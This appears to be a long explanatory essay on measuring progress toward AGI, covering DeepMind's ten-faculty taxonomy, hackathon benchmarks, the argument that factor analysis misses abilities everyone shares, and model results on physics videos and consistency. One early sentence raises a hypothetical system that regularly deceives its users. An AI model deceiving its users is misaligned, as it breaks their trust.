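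The 99th percentile is a safer threshold. At most 1% of people beat a system at that level on any given faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one of the ten. The system therefore matches or beats at least 90% of people on all ten, however scores on the faculties are correlated.

### What the framework leaves out

Speed is worth 10 points in the AGI Score but isn't one of the ten faculties. The paper that proposes the faculties treats speed as partly cognitive, because a better strategy solves a problem sooner, but notes that it also depends on hardware and network connections. It still recommends measuring speed across all the faculties, because a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time, and an assistant that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

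They also set aside propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Examples are how willing it is to take risks and how well it follows human values. They consider propensities critical to decisions about releasing a system but beyond the scope of their paper. As a result, two systems could have identical profiles even if one regularly deceives its users and the other never does.

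The taxonomy leaves out creativity because researchers disagree about what it is and how to measure it. On a common definition, a creative product is both new and good, but judgments of quality are subjective, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. The paper also suggests that newness and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. The taxonomy does include some ingredients of creativity, such as cognitive flexibility under executive functions and world knowledge under memory.

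These tests don't replace a trial of the system in its intended job. The paper treats the two as complementary, because a cognitive profile might explain why a system failed at work, while a trial gives a company better grounds for deciding whether to use it.

### Who decides what belongs on the list

The authors hypothesize that the ten faculties capture the main abilities a system needs to be both highly capable and highly general. They chose the faculties with feedback from other researchers, including Hernández-Orallo, and cite research for most of them, but they give no rule for deciding what belongs on the list. A factor analyst can support a list with a table of correlations, although deciding which factors are the same can take judgement, as it did for Carroll. The ten faculties divide a large subject sensibly, like the chapters of a psychology textbook, but another author could divide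 it differently.

Some of the divisions between faculties are loose. According to the appendix, psychologists often count the control of attention as an executive function, knowledge of one's own abilities could be a special case of world knowledge, and tests may not be able to separate learning from memory. These overlaps would hardly matter in a checklist of what to test, but they matter more when a profile depends on the score for each faculty. If testers moved a system's worst ability into a faculty where it was otherwise strong, the average there might stay above the median and the weakness would disappear from the profile.

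The hypothesis suggests what evidence could change the list. The paper predicts that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If a system did terribly on tests of metacognition but still managed everything that people manage, that would be a reason to take metacognition off the list. If a system did well on all ten faculties but still failed at ordinary tasks, the list would be missing something. To check either, researchers would need a broad set of real tasks chosen without the ten faculties in mind. The paper acknowledges that the link between the faculties and real-world performance still needs empirical work.

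Even then, a missing faculty might be hard to recognise because some of the ten are so broad. The paper defines problem solving as the ability to find effective solutions to domain-specific problems, and almost any failure at a task fits that description. A defender of the list could always reply that the tests of problem solving weren't good enough. The narrower abilities in the appendix are easier to challenge, because a critic can name a specific ability and check whether it is listed.

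Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy "very much a starting point" and say they did not intend it as the definitive account of cognition. They think some human abilities probably won't matter for machines, and they expect machines to develop abilities that don't fit the list. Some systems can already do things people can't, such as sensing their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, or producing images directly. They also admit that one entry, generating internal thoughts, may be impossible to test.

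### The hackathon and its results

Drawing up a profile requires tests for all ten faculties. The paper reports many useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps elsewhere, and many of the good benchmarks were fully public. Google DeepMind said it was working with academics on private tests. It also sought help from the public. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions, covering the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design a benchmark and try it on leading models. Half of the $200,000 in prizes was for the top two entries on each faculty, and the other half was for four grand prizes of $25,000. The organisers hoped that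 outsiders would bring knowledge a laboratory lacks, according to an account of a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026).

The results came out on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the software tools website nocode.tech. One grand prize went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also repeats complaints from users of the forum Hacker News that an AI system had written another winning entry, but it offers no other evidence.

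The benchmark Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. One of its two makers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

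The other set is a simplified Pokémon battle in which the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found an ideal match on its third turn but kept trying its other creatures to confirm that they were worse. It settled on a choice at around turn 13, just as the game reversed the strengths, and then failed to explore again. The set's maker saw this as a sign of both poor working memory and inflexibility.

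Five people tried the games and found them trivial. That suggests a gap between people and some models, but five testers are far from a representative sample. The maker also cautions that a different prompt might have produced better play, and that there is no evidence that success in the games carries over to real work.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry on executive functions that shows more clearly why a human baseline matters. Models had to draw up staff rotas with between 105 and 3,360 slots, and a program that could calculate the best possible rota scored their rotas from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 100 on the small rotas and 53.8 on the large. The published results include no human scores. A person filling thousands of slots by hand might well score lower than 53.8,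 which would put the model at a high percentile even though its score looks mediocre.

Tests of metacognition raise the same difficulty. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), a hackathon entry, gave seven models 100 questions each, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58. These scores rank the models against one another but don't compare them with people. It is also unclear whether such tests measure metacognition. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), a set of tests also on Kaggle, compares models' confidence with how often they are right, but Oliveira warns that it is not a validated scale of metacognition.

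In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched a separate Kaggle benchmark for tasks that people find easy. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) describes 544 elementary questions in text and images, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark tests whether models get such questions right every time, even when the wording changes slightly, and leading models had improved significantly over the previous six months. Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026) reports that the company also offered $50,000 in prizes for everyday tasks that models still get wrong. Google sorted the questions into 20 "foundational capabilities", but its announcement did not link these to the ten faculties or give a human baseline.

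## The argument that shared abilities drop out of the map

The CHC map records how people differ from one another, but adults don't differ much in everything they can do. A low-variation ability is one that nearly all healthy adults have to about the same degree, such as knowing that a cup still exists after someone shuts it in a cupboard. An ability like this could be essential to human thought and still leave almost no trace in test scores. That possibility is the basis of an argument against the psychometric definition:

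1. Psychologists drew the map from differences between people's test scores.
2. An ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to those differences.
3. The map can therefore omit that ability, however important it is.
4. The omission does no harm when psychologists test people, because everyone they test has the ability anyway.
5. A machine might not have it.

It follows that a machine could satisfy every entry on a list taken from the map and still lack something that every adult has.

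A buyer's guide to cars has the same limitation. It lists each model's price, fuel use and boot space, but leaves out the steering wheel because every car has one. Buyers don't need to be told this, but an engineer who had never seen a car and used the guide as a specification could build one that met every requirement and couldn't be steered.

### Who has made the argument

The fullest version of the argument is in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014), a response to colleagues who wanted programs to pass standardised school science tests as a step towards scientific reasoning. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that examiners write these tests for human students and so leave out whatever "any fool knows", since there is no point in asking a question that everybody will get right.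 His examples include the facts that a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag and that folding the watermelon won't help. He wrote that a program might be able to manipulate the equations of general relativity but have no idea how things work in the ordinary world.

Davis checked this against a practice paper for the physics SAT, an American university admissions test. He counted eight questions out of 75 that drew on knowledge of everyday things, most of them only slightly. In the one question that drew on it richly, a passenger on a plane with the blinds down dangles a ring on a chain, sees it point straight at the floor, and has to work out whether the plane could be speeding up. To see that it couldn't, a student has to know that the floor of a plane is parallel to its wings, and to picture someone holding a chain with a ring on the end. Nearly all the questions on New York's science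 test for fourth-graders involved everyday things, but none tested anything as basic as the fact that a dead cow never comes back to life.

These examples predate large language models, and GPT-4 earned full marks for common sense in the ten-domain definition. But Davis's point about how examiners choose their questions doesn't depend on what programs could do in 2014.

Other researchers have made shorter or broader versions of this argument. According to *A Survey of Question Answering for Math and Science Problem* (2017), Weston and colleagues argued in 2015 that standardised maths and science tests can't test common sense. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, objected that human intelligence tests rely on assumptions about the test-taker that are likely to be false for a computer, such as that it isn't just a collection of algorithms for answering IQ questions. Legg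 later helped write the taxonomic definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, likewise found that test designers' unstated assumptions about people are hard to enforce with machines.

Bringsjord and Schimanski took the opposite view. Hernández-Orallo reports that they considered something intelligent if and only if it does extremely well on every properly validated intelligence test. But if those tests omit what everyone can do, excelling at all of them isn't enough to be intelligent.

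Critics of the CHC-based definition have made similar arguments, but not this one. Burnell and colleagues say the definition doesn't cover the full breadth of human cognition, but they don't trace the gap to factor analysis. *a bad definition of agi*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes language models as lacking "something that most humans have", then argues against the ban on outside tools and the assumption that a mind is a single unit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate problem of whether a test that works on people measures the same thing in a machine.

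The five-step version combines Davis's point about exam questions with a fact about factor analysis. It needs both because Hendrycks and colleagues took a list of abilities from CHC theory and could have tested them with any questions they liked, so the fault would have to be in the list itself.

### What factor analysis does with an ability everyone shares

The standard factor model treats a person's score on a test as a sum. With two factors, it is

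score = average + (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + remainder

Each factor here stands for how far the person is above or below the average on that ability, and the remainder is whatever is specific to the test or due to luck. To see what the model predicts about a whole set of tests, an analyst works with variances and covariances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A covariance is the average of x times y, where x and y are a person's distances from the mean on two tests, and dividing it by the spread of both tests gives the correlation. The model's prediction is

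Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances among the tests, Λ is the table of loadings, Λᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, Φ holds the variances and covariances of the factors, and Θ holds the variances of the remainders.

For two tests, A and B, that depend on two unrelated factors, this comes down to

covariance of A and B = (a₁ × b₁ × variance of factor₁) + (a₂ × b₂ × variance of factor₂)

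Here a₁ and a₂ are the loadings of test A, and b₁ and b₂ are those of test B. If everyone has the same amount of the second ability, its variance is zero, so the second term is zero however large a₂ and b₂ are. The second ability also cannot covary with the first, because it does not differ between people.

An ability that everyone has to the same degree affects only the average score. Suppose that people gain 5 points on a puzzle test for each unit of skill at following instructions, and that every adult has 6 units. Following instructions then adds 30 points to every score, which doesn't change anyone's distance from the average or any correlation. A machine without this skill would lose all 30 points, and no analysis of the human correlations could have predicted that loss.

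Real abilities may work more like requirements than like amounts added to a score, so that a person who can't follow the instructions scores zero. Shared abilities still drop out of the map, because if everyone in the sample can follow the instructions, the data look just like data from a test that doesn't require following any.

Few abilities are the same in everyone, but one that varies only slightly is nearly as hard to detect as one that doesn't vary at all. Suppose two tests depend equally on reasoning and on a second ability whose standard deviation is a tenth that of reasoning, so its variance is a hundredth as large. If the rest of each test's score varies as much as reasoning does, the two tests correlate at 0.502, compared with 0.500 if nobody differed in the second ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance typically shifts a correlation of that size by about 0.02.

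### Questions that nearly everyone gets right

Shared abilities usually drop out earlier than this, when test makers choose their questions. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a question that a share p of people get right has a variance of p × (1 − p). The variance is 0.25 when half of them get it right and 0.0099 when 99% do.

A question's pass rate also limits how strongly it can correlate with other questions. The table shows the highest correlation it can have with a question that half of people get right.

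| Share who pass | Variance | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | None, because the formula divides by zero |

In a group of 1,000 people, ten fail the question that 99% pass, and 500 fail the harder one. The correlation between the two questions is highest if all ten are among the 500. Even then it is only 0.10, because the other 490 people who failed the harder question passed the easy one.

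This limit applies to the ordinary correlation between passes and fails. Psychometricians can instead calculate a tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly the abilities behind two questions are correlated and can exceed 0.10. But the estimate would depend on ten people, some of whom may have misread the question or pressed the wrong key.

Test makers normally discard a question if its scores have almost no variance and almost no correlation with the rest of the test. According to Kyllonen, a good measure of human ability assesses individuals reliably, loads highly on its factor, and correlates highly with other measures of that factor. A measure can't have any of these qualities unless people's scores on it differ.

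Testing a wider range of abilities doesn't solve the problem. Kyllonen describes how an American army unit in the Second World War developed tests for every conceivable mental function, including judgement, foresight and planning. But a test that every recruit passed would have been useless for choosing among them, whatever it measured.

### Effects that nearly everyone shows

Psychologists study what people have in common, but mostly in a different branch of the subject. In 1957 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided psychology into two disciplines. In one, psychologists ran experiments to find out how people in general respond to a change in conditions. In the other, which includes the work behind the CHC map, they took the differences between people as their data and studied them using correlations. Cronbach wanted to combine the two. He wrote that "Individual differences have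 been an annoyance rather than a challenge to the experimenter". They are an annoyance because variation between people makes an experimental effect harder to detect.

Sixty years later, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explained in *The reliability paradox* why a task that suits one discipline may fail in the other. Experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly everyone shows it and it recurs whenever someone repeats the experiment, while researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks them in the same order each time. The Stroop effect, the delay in naming the ink colour of a mismatched colour word, easily meets the experimenters' standard. When a group of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, every attempt to reproduce the Stroop effect succeeded.

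To test the other kind of reliability, Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. Fifty students in one study and 62 in another did the Stroop task, a task in which they had to ignore distracting arrows, and two tasks that required them to hold back a key press. A third study gave 42 students three tasks on attention, perception and the mental link between numbers and space. Each task took between 600 and 720 trials per session. To measure how well a task ranked people, the researchers calculated

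reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

As a made-up example of the formula, suppose that the Stroop delay averages 60 milliseconds, that measurement error has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 milliseconds, and that nothing changes between sessions. If people's true delays have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, reliability is 1,600 / (1,600 + 400), or 0.8. If that standard deviation is only 10 milliseconds, reliability falls to 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2, although the task is just as precise. The second case is better for an experimenter, because the average delay is 2.7 times the standard deviation of the observed scores instead of 1.3 times, so it takes fewer participants to show that the effect exists.

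Real tasks of this kind often rank people poorly. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* notes that several research groups, including Hedge and colleagues, have reported low reliability or weak correlations between tasks. *Reliability and statistical power* uses the Stroop task as its example. The Stroop delay is easy to demonstrate even in a small sample, but people's ranks often change when researchers measure it twice. Test makers select for large differences between people, and experimenters may have unintentionally done the opposite. According to *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, tasks that became popular because they produced strong effects may, in effect, have been selected for small differences between people.

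These findings partly support the argument. They confirm that a process can be present in almost everyone and still produce scores poorly suited to correlation, but they don't show that people have the process to the same degree. Many of these scores come from subtracting one reaction time from another, which adds error, and error also lowers reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (Kucina et al., 2023) describes tasks redesigned so that participants had to pay more attention to the conflicting information. Across five experiments, an arrows task and a task that combined Stroop with a similar test reliably measured differences between people in fewer than 100 trials each. People did differ in how well they handled conflict, and the standard tasks had measured those differences poorly.

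### Invisible, unlisted, untested or missing

The factor model establishes only that a shared ability cannot be detected in data from people. Three further claims each need their own evidence: that the ability is missing from a definition's list, that nobody tests it, and that machines lack it.

An ability can be on the list even if people differ too little in it for it to show up in the data. Nearly every adult knows what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and Hendrycks and colleagues ask about it under common sense. They also leave smell out of their ten domains, although people differ in it and CHC theory includes it.

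Tests can also depend on an ability that the list omits. Following instructions has no entry of its own among the ten domains, but a system that couldn't do it would fail nearly every task. The taxonomic definition, by contrast, lists generating internal thoughts, which Burnell and colleagues concede may be impossible to test.

Finally, whether an ability is tested doesn't determine whether a machine has it. GPT-5's clearest weakness is storing new long-term memories, an ability that CHC theory includes, so testing the abilities on the theory's list revealed the weakness. Anyone who claims that a machine has passed but lacks a shared ability has to name the ability, show that neither the list nor the tests cover it, and test the machine for it directly.

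### Evidence from children and patients

A defender of the psychometric definition can reply that CHC theory depends on more than correlations. Its supporters also cite evidence from child development, ageing and brain injury, such as the different ages at which fluid and crystallised ability peak.

This evidence has mostly helped psychologists decide whether abilities they could already measure were separate. Adults already differed on tests of fluid and crystallised ability, for example, and differences in how the two change with age gave a further reason to separate them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe CHC theory as "primarily derived" from factor analysis. In principle, a study of patients could add an ability that does not vary among healthy adults. That addition would be sound, but it would rest on the kind of evidence behind the taxonomic definition.

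A related reply is that abilities which hardly vary among healthy adults vary a great deal among small children and people with brain damage. Only half of three-year-olds might correctly answer a question that every adult gets right, and an even split gives the question the greatest possible variance. If researchers analysed children and adults together, the shared abilities would reappear.

Shared abilities would reappear in tests of children, but factor analysis might not separate them. Suppose that hopping on one foot and naming colours are unrelated among children of the same age, and that 10% of three-year-olds and 90% of five-year-olds can do each. In a group with equal numbers of both ages, the two skills correlate at 0.64 because older children are better at both. A factor analyst who ignored age would see a single ability. One who compared only children of the same age would avoid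 this mistake, but would need a separate study for each stage at which some ability still varies.

Test makers seldom collect the necessary data in one place anyway. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) notes that tests for adults rely on certain existing abilities and knowledge, so children of different ages and adults with various disorders generally need other versions. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) makes a similar observation about children and disabled people. Even when a single battery covers ages two to 90, examiners normally start adults on harder questions and give them credit for the easy ones, assuming they would have answered them correctly.

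Clinical tests are a better answer. Davis allowed that tests for cognitive impairment might not have the gap he found in exams, since a doctor who suspects dementia has reason to ask questions that healthy people find very easy. Hendrycks and colleagues cite one such test, Test Your Memory, and a battery for executive functions. Kyllonen cites Jewsbury, Bowden and Strauss (2016) on how CHC theory can accommodate tests of executive functions. The argument therefore applies less to the psychometric definition than it would to a list drawn only from healthy adults.

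Doctors, however, write tests for the losses they see in people. No known injury leaves a patient able to do calculus but convinced that a watermelon can be folded, so clinics don't test for this. A machine that learned in a completely different way might have gaps that no patient has had.

### Adding the missing abilities by hand

A definition can also include abilities that the map omits. Hendrycks and colleagues added theory of mind, planning and several other entries. Under visual processing, they included judging whether the events in a short video are physically plausible, which most people can do without trying.

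If a critic names a shared ability that is missing, the next version of the definition can include it, which resolves the complaint about that ability. But the century of factor analysis is not evidence that the additions are complete, because they are there to cover what factor analysis can't detect.

Abilities that everyone has are also hard to notice. The LessWrong essay that finds language models lacking something most humans have admits that it's hard to say exactly what. Davis wrote dozens of questions, such as whether a person can see a jacket a mile away, to fill the gap he had found in science exams. He explained that many are about containers because he had worked on reasoning about containers for years. Many are about astronomy partly because he likes it, and none are about electric circuits because he finds them boring. He offered the questions as examples and warned against using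 them as a benchmark. A longer list by a larger group would be less lopsided, but its coverage would still depend on what the group happened to think of.

Davis thought it legitimate to worry that AI researchers who write their own tests will choose problems that suit their methods, but he expected this to cause much less distortion than borrowing tests designed for people. That seems right for abilities that people share, where the borrowed tests are least useful.

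### Whether hard tasks already test the shared abilities

The remaining objection is that shared abilities don't need separate tests, because harder tasks depend on those abilities. Someone who can describe a chemistry experiment surely knows that liquid runs out of a test tube held upside down. On this view, a machine that passes the hard tasks must also have the simple abilities.

Davis anticipated this objection. After reading the exams, he judged that a program could pass them with very little basic knowledge of the world, although understanding a biology textbook or a real experiment constantly requires such knowledge. One question from the fourth-grade test gives the noon temperature in a New York city on four successive Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees Fahrenheit, and asks students to predict the fifth. The expected answer is 54, which a program can reach with only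 a rule for continuing number sequences. Davis pointed out that it would be much harder to write a program that could identify why the question makes no sense.

With people, the step from a hard task to a simple ability is usually safe, but the task itself contributes little to that safety. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability,

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with the ability / chance of passing without it)

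Suppose that 999 adults in 1,000 have some basic ability, and that people with it are twice as likely to pass an exam as people without it. The odds that a given adult has the ability are 999 to 1 before the exam and 1,998 to 1 after a pass. The examiner was already almost certain, and could reasonably have assumed the ability without the exam.

Nobody knows the starting odds for a new kind of machine. If they are even, the same exam moves them only to 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the machine passed without the ability. The fraction on the right of the formula may also be smaller for machines, because a program can learn from a library of past exam papers without ever handling cups or water. A child handles them for years before learning any chemistry, and has no such library.

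People easily make the inference anyway, as they did with one such program. In 2013 Ohlsson and colleagues tested ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, on questions from an intelligence test for small children. They called their paper *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*, and newspapers reported that an AI was as clever as a young child. Davis replied that a four-year-old can make up stories, chat and invent words, while ConceptNet could do none of these. Ohlsson and colleagues later changed the title. A four-year-old's score is good evidence of the child's other abilities because four-year-olds are alike in so many ways, but ConceptNet wasn't like them.

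Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They test narrow abilities separately because a system might solve a general task through "compensatory strategies", using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. Separate testing works for the abilities on their list, but to test a shared ability that isn't on it, they would have to rely on the harder tasks.

The objection does hold when a task can't be done without the ability, because a system that lacks it then has almost no chance of passing, so a pass shows that the system has it. Short exam questions rarely come close to meeting this condition. Open-ended work comes closer, because someone running a real laboratory keeps having to deal with spills and broken equipment that no shortcut covers. Davis recommended moving toward such work, with tasks such as understanding equipment manuals and guiding robots.

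A tester can also change a question so that the shortcut gives a foolish answer. If the New York temperatures kept rising by 3 degrees a week, they would reach 171 degrees by the last Wednesday in December. Asking a system for both the following week's temperature and the December one would show whether it knows anything about weather.

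## Which shared abilities the definitions cover, and how machines do on them

Seven abilities are plausible examples of the gaps that the argument about shared abilities predicts: knowing how objects behave when out of sight, common sense, answering simple questions correctly every time, remembering new things for days, learning an unfamiliar environment without instructions, noticing that one doesn't know something, and keeping to a goal through a long task.

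An ability supports the argument only if healthy adults differ little in it, the ten-domain list leaves it out, and machines do badly at it. The DeepMind list is a useful comparison because it might include abilities that factor analysis missed.

### What some people can do and what nearly everyone can do

Researchers sometimes call a test easy for humans if every item has been solved by someone, even if many individuals could not solve them all. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs competitions for AI systems, built ARC-AGI-2 from puzzles with coloured grids. A test-taker sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, but the average test-taker scored 60%.

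A puzzle can easily meet that condition. If ten people try one and each has a 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 99.8% of the time.

Adults differ a lot on ARC-AGI-2. A question that 60% of people get right has a variance of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, which makes it useful for distinguishing between people. The puzzles also resemble the matrices that Hendrycks and colleagues use to test induction, which is worth 4 points on their list. A machine that fails the puzzles has a weakness in fluid reasoning, one of the best-documented abilities in CHC theory, so its failure isn't evidence about abilities that factor analysis can't detect.

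To show that an ability is shared, researchers need to know how many individuals have it. A group's best or combined result isn't enough.

### Objects that are out of sight

Adults assume that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a wall. Psychologists call this understanding object permanence. They can test it in babies who are too young to talk by showing them an ordinary event and an impossible one, and timing how long they look at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that it surprised the baby.

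*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta, 2025) adapted this method for machines. The researchers used a game engine to make 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each. The videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and can't pass through one another. In every scene, something goes out of view, either because an object blocks it or because the camera moves.

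The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos have a brick obstacle and two don't, and in each pair the ball carries straight on once and changes course once. The ball can carry straight on only if the brick isn't there. A system that uses only the ball's path will therefore get half the answers right, no better than guessing.

Three people rated each video on a scale from completely implausible to very plausible, and the researchers took the majority view. It was right for 96.4% of the videos in the main set and 92.4% in a harder set whose answers Meta has kept private. One person alone would probably do a little worse. If each rater is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are right with probability 3p² − 2p³. To produce these majority scores, each rater would then need to be right only 89%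 of the time on the main set and 83% on the harder one. But people tend to misjudge the same confusing videos, so individuals probably did better than that. Adults are good at the task, but the published averages don't show how much individuals differ.

The researchers showed videos to multimodal language models, which can process images as well as text, and asked whether the events were plausible. They also tested models built to predict what comes next in a video. They measured these models' prediction error, which should be larger for an impossible event if the model has learned ordinary physics.

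No model did much better than chance, which is 50%. On the private set, Meta's V-JEPA 2, a predictive model, scored 56.4%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 53.2%. Results on the main set were similar, even though the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, an earlier test that used simple scenes with little variation, but only 54.7% on the private set of IntPhys 2, which uses realistic scenes and moving cameras. Whatever it had learned about objects in the simple scenes didn't carry over to the realistic ones, whereas a person's knowledge would.

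The cause of the low scores is unclear. The language models could process only a limited number of frames from each video, and the predictive models worked on short stretches at a time. A model that has learned that objects persist can still lose track of a hidden one if it has seen or retained too little of the scene. The human raters also watched ten normal videos before they started, while the language models had only written instructions because they couldn't take in that many videos at once. Developers have since replaced the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, so these results can't show what the systems of late 2026 can do.

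The ten-domain list by Hendrycks and colleagues partly covers this ability, through a task that involves judging whether a short video is physically plausible. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for visual perception, but those points also cover naming objects and describing pictures, so the score doesn't separately measure a system's knowledge of hidden objects. Burnell and colleagues list intuitive physics twice, as knowledge about the world and as a kind of problem solving.

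Tests with robots add the difficulty of moving things. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. This is weak evidence that the models don't understand fragility, because they may have understood it but lacked the control to act on it. Another group, working with real robot arms, asked OpenAI's Astra to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version.

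### Common sense in words

Davis complained that exams omit what "any fool knows." Nearly all adults can tell whether a watermelon fits into a sandwich bag, but programs in 2014 had no general way to answer such questions. This gap between people and machines has since narrowed more than any of the others. The ten-domain list gives 2 points for common sense, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned them.

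The DeepMind list also includes common sense, which Burnell and colleagues divide into general, causal, temporal, spatial and physical knowledge. These five kinds cover most of Davis's examples. Knowing that a dead cow stays dead is causal knowledge, for instance, and the watermelon example requires spatial knowledge.

However, success with words doesn't guarantee success with pictures. GPT-4 could say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, was barely better than guessing at telling videos of physically possible events from impossible ones. A person who can explain that balls don't pass through bricks will normally notice when one does, but a machine may not, so testers have to check each medium separately. If a list files common sense under general knowledge, testers can easily stop after the written questions.

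### Getting simple questions right every time

An adult may miscount the coffee mugs in a picture but will usually get the number right on a second look. AI models can also fail at such questions, sometimes just after answering the same one correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens.

They began with mistakes that people had posted on social media after the release of new models. They sorted these into narrow skills and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a model's failure look absurd. It also had to trip up at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at least once in four attempts. The finished exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, each family built around a question that qualified.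 One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. (Four.)

The team gave the exam to 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single attempt, and they could solve every family when one success in several attempts was enough. When a model had to solve all four versions across repeated attempts, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, the best scored 92.4%, and another model scored only 18.6%.

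Some of that fall is simple arithmetic. If a system gets each question right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a person who slips on one easy question in 100 would get 16 in a row right 85% of the time, while someone who slips on one in 1,000 would do so 98% of the time. These two people look almost identical on any single question, so requiring perfect consistency might reveal differences between adults that an ordinary test would miss.

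It is therefore unclear whether this ability varies little. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that "a majority of humans can complete", a much weaker condition than requiring nearly everybody to complete them every time. A fair comparison would give people the same repeated questions and count their slips. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared people with 25 language models on everyday knowledge, used a method that could help identify slips. When any of the 49 people in a follow-up sample got a question wrong, the researchers inserted it again later and asked for a written reason. Someone who had guessed or misread the question would often change the answer, but someone with a mistaken belief would probably repeat it.

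The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at simple questions, because it consists of questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. According to Rojas, 58% of the questions include an image, but errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Nearly a third of all wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and almost a quarter involved miscounting. Extra time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Both lists already cover visual perception, so to that extent the exam measures a known weakness more thoroughly.

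Neither list has a separate entry for consistency. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between attempts as a source of uncertainty in the score, which makes sense for estimating a system's average ability. But a company that lets a model process invoices unsupervised needs each invoice to be right the first time.

Of the seven candidates, consistency comes closest to being a weakness that the CHC-based list misses. The DeepMind list also omits it, even though it could have included anything that cognitive science had established, so factor analysis can't be the whole reason for the omission. Consistency describes how a system uses all its abilities, which makes it awkward to place on any list of separate ones.

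### Remembering for days

Nearly every healthy adult who hears a story on Monday can recount some of it on Wednesday, but how much they remember varies a good deal. CHC theory includes memory for new things because of this variation. The list of abilities used to test GPT-5 draws on CHC theory, so it also includes this ability, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

An ability that everyone has can therefore still show up clearly in test data if people differ in how much of it they have. The argument about shared abilities applies only where there is little variation of either kind.

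The DeepMind list covers the same abilities under its learning and memory faculties. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from text they are given, and think that a robust system should be able to retain new knowledge and skills. They call it a failure of learning when a system can recall old facts but never takes in a new one, and a failure of memory when it takes in a new fact but later loses it.

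The two definitions could still give different results for a particular system. Suppose a developer adds a notebook where a model records what users tell it, then reads it at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid such aids when they test memory, so the model would still score zero. Burnell and colleagues would normally test the system with its built-in tools, and the notebook might earn it a good score. They concede that tools can spoil a test. If a system looks up a historical event on the internet, for example, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. A notebook is a harder case because the system itself wrote what it later reads, but people with amnesia also use notebooks without having recovered their memory.

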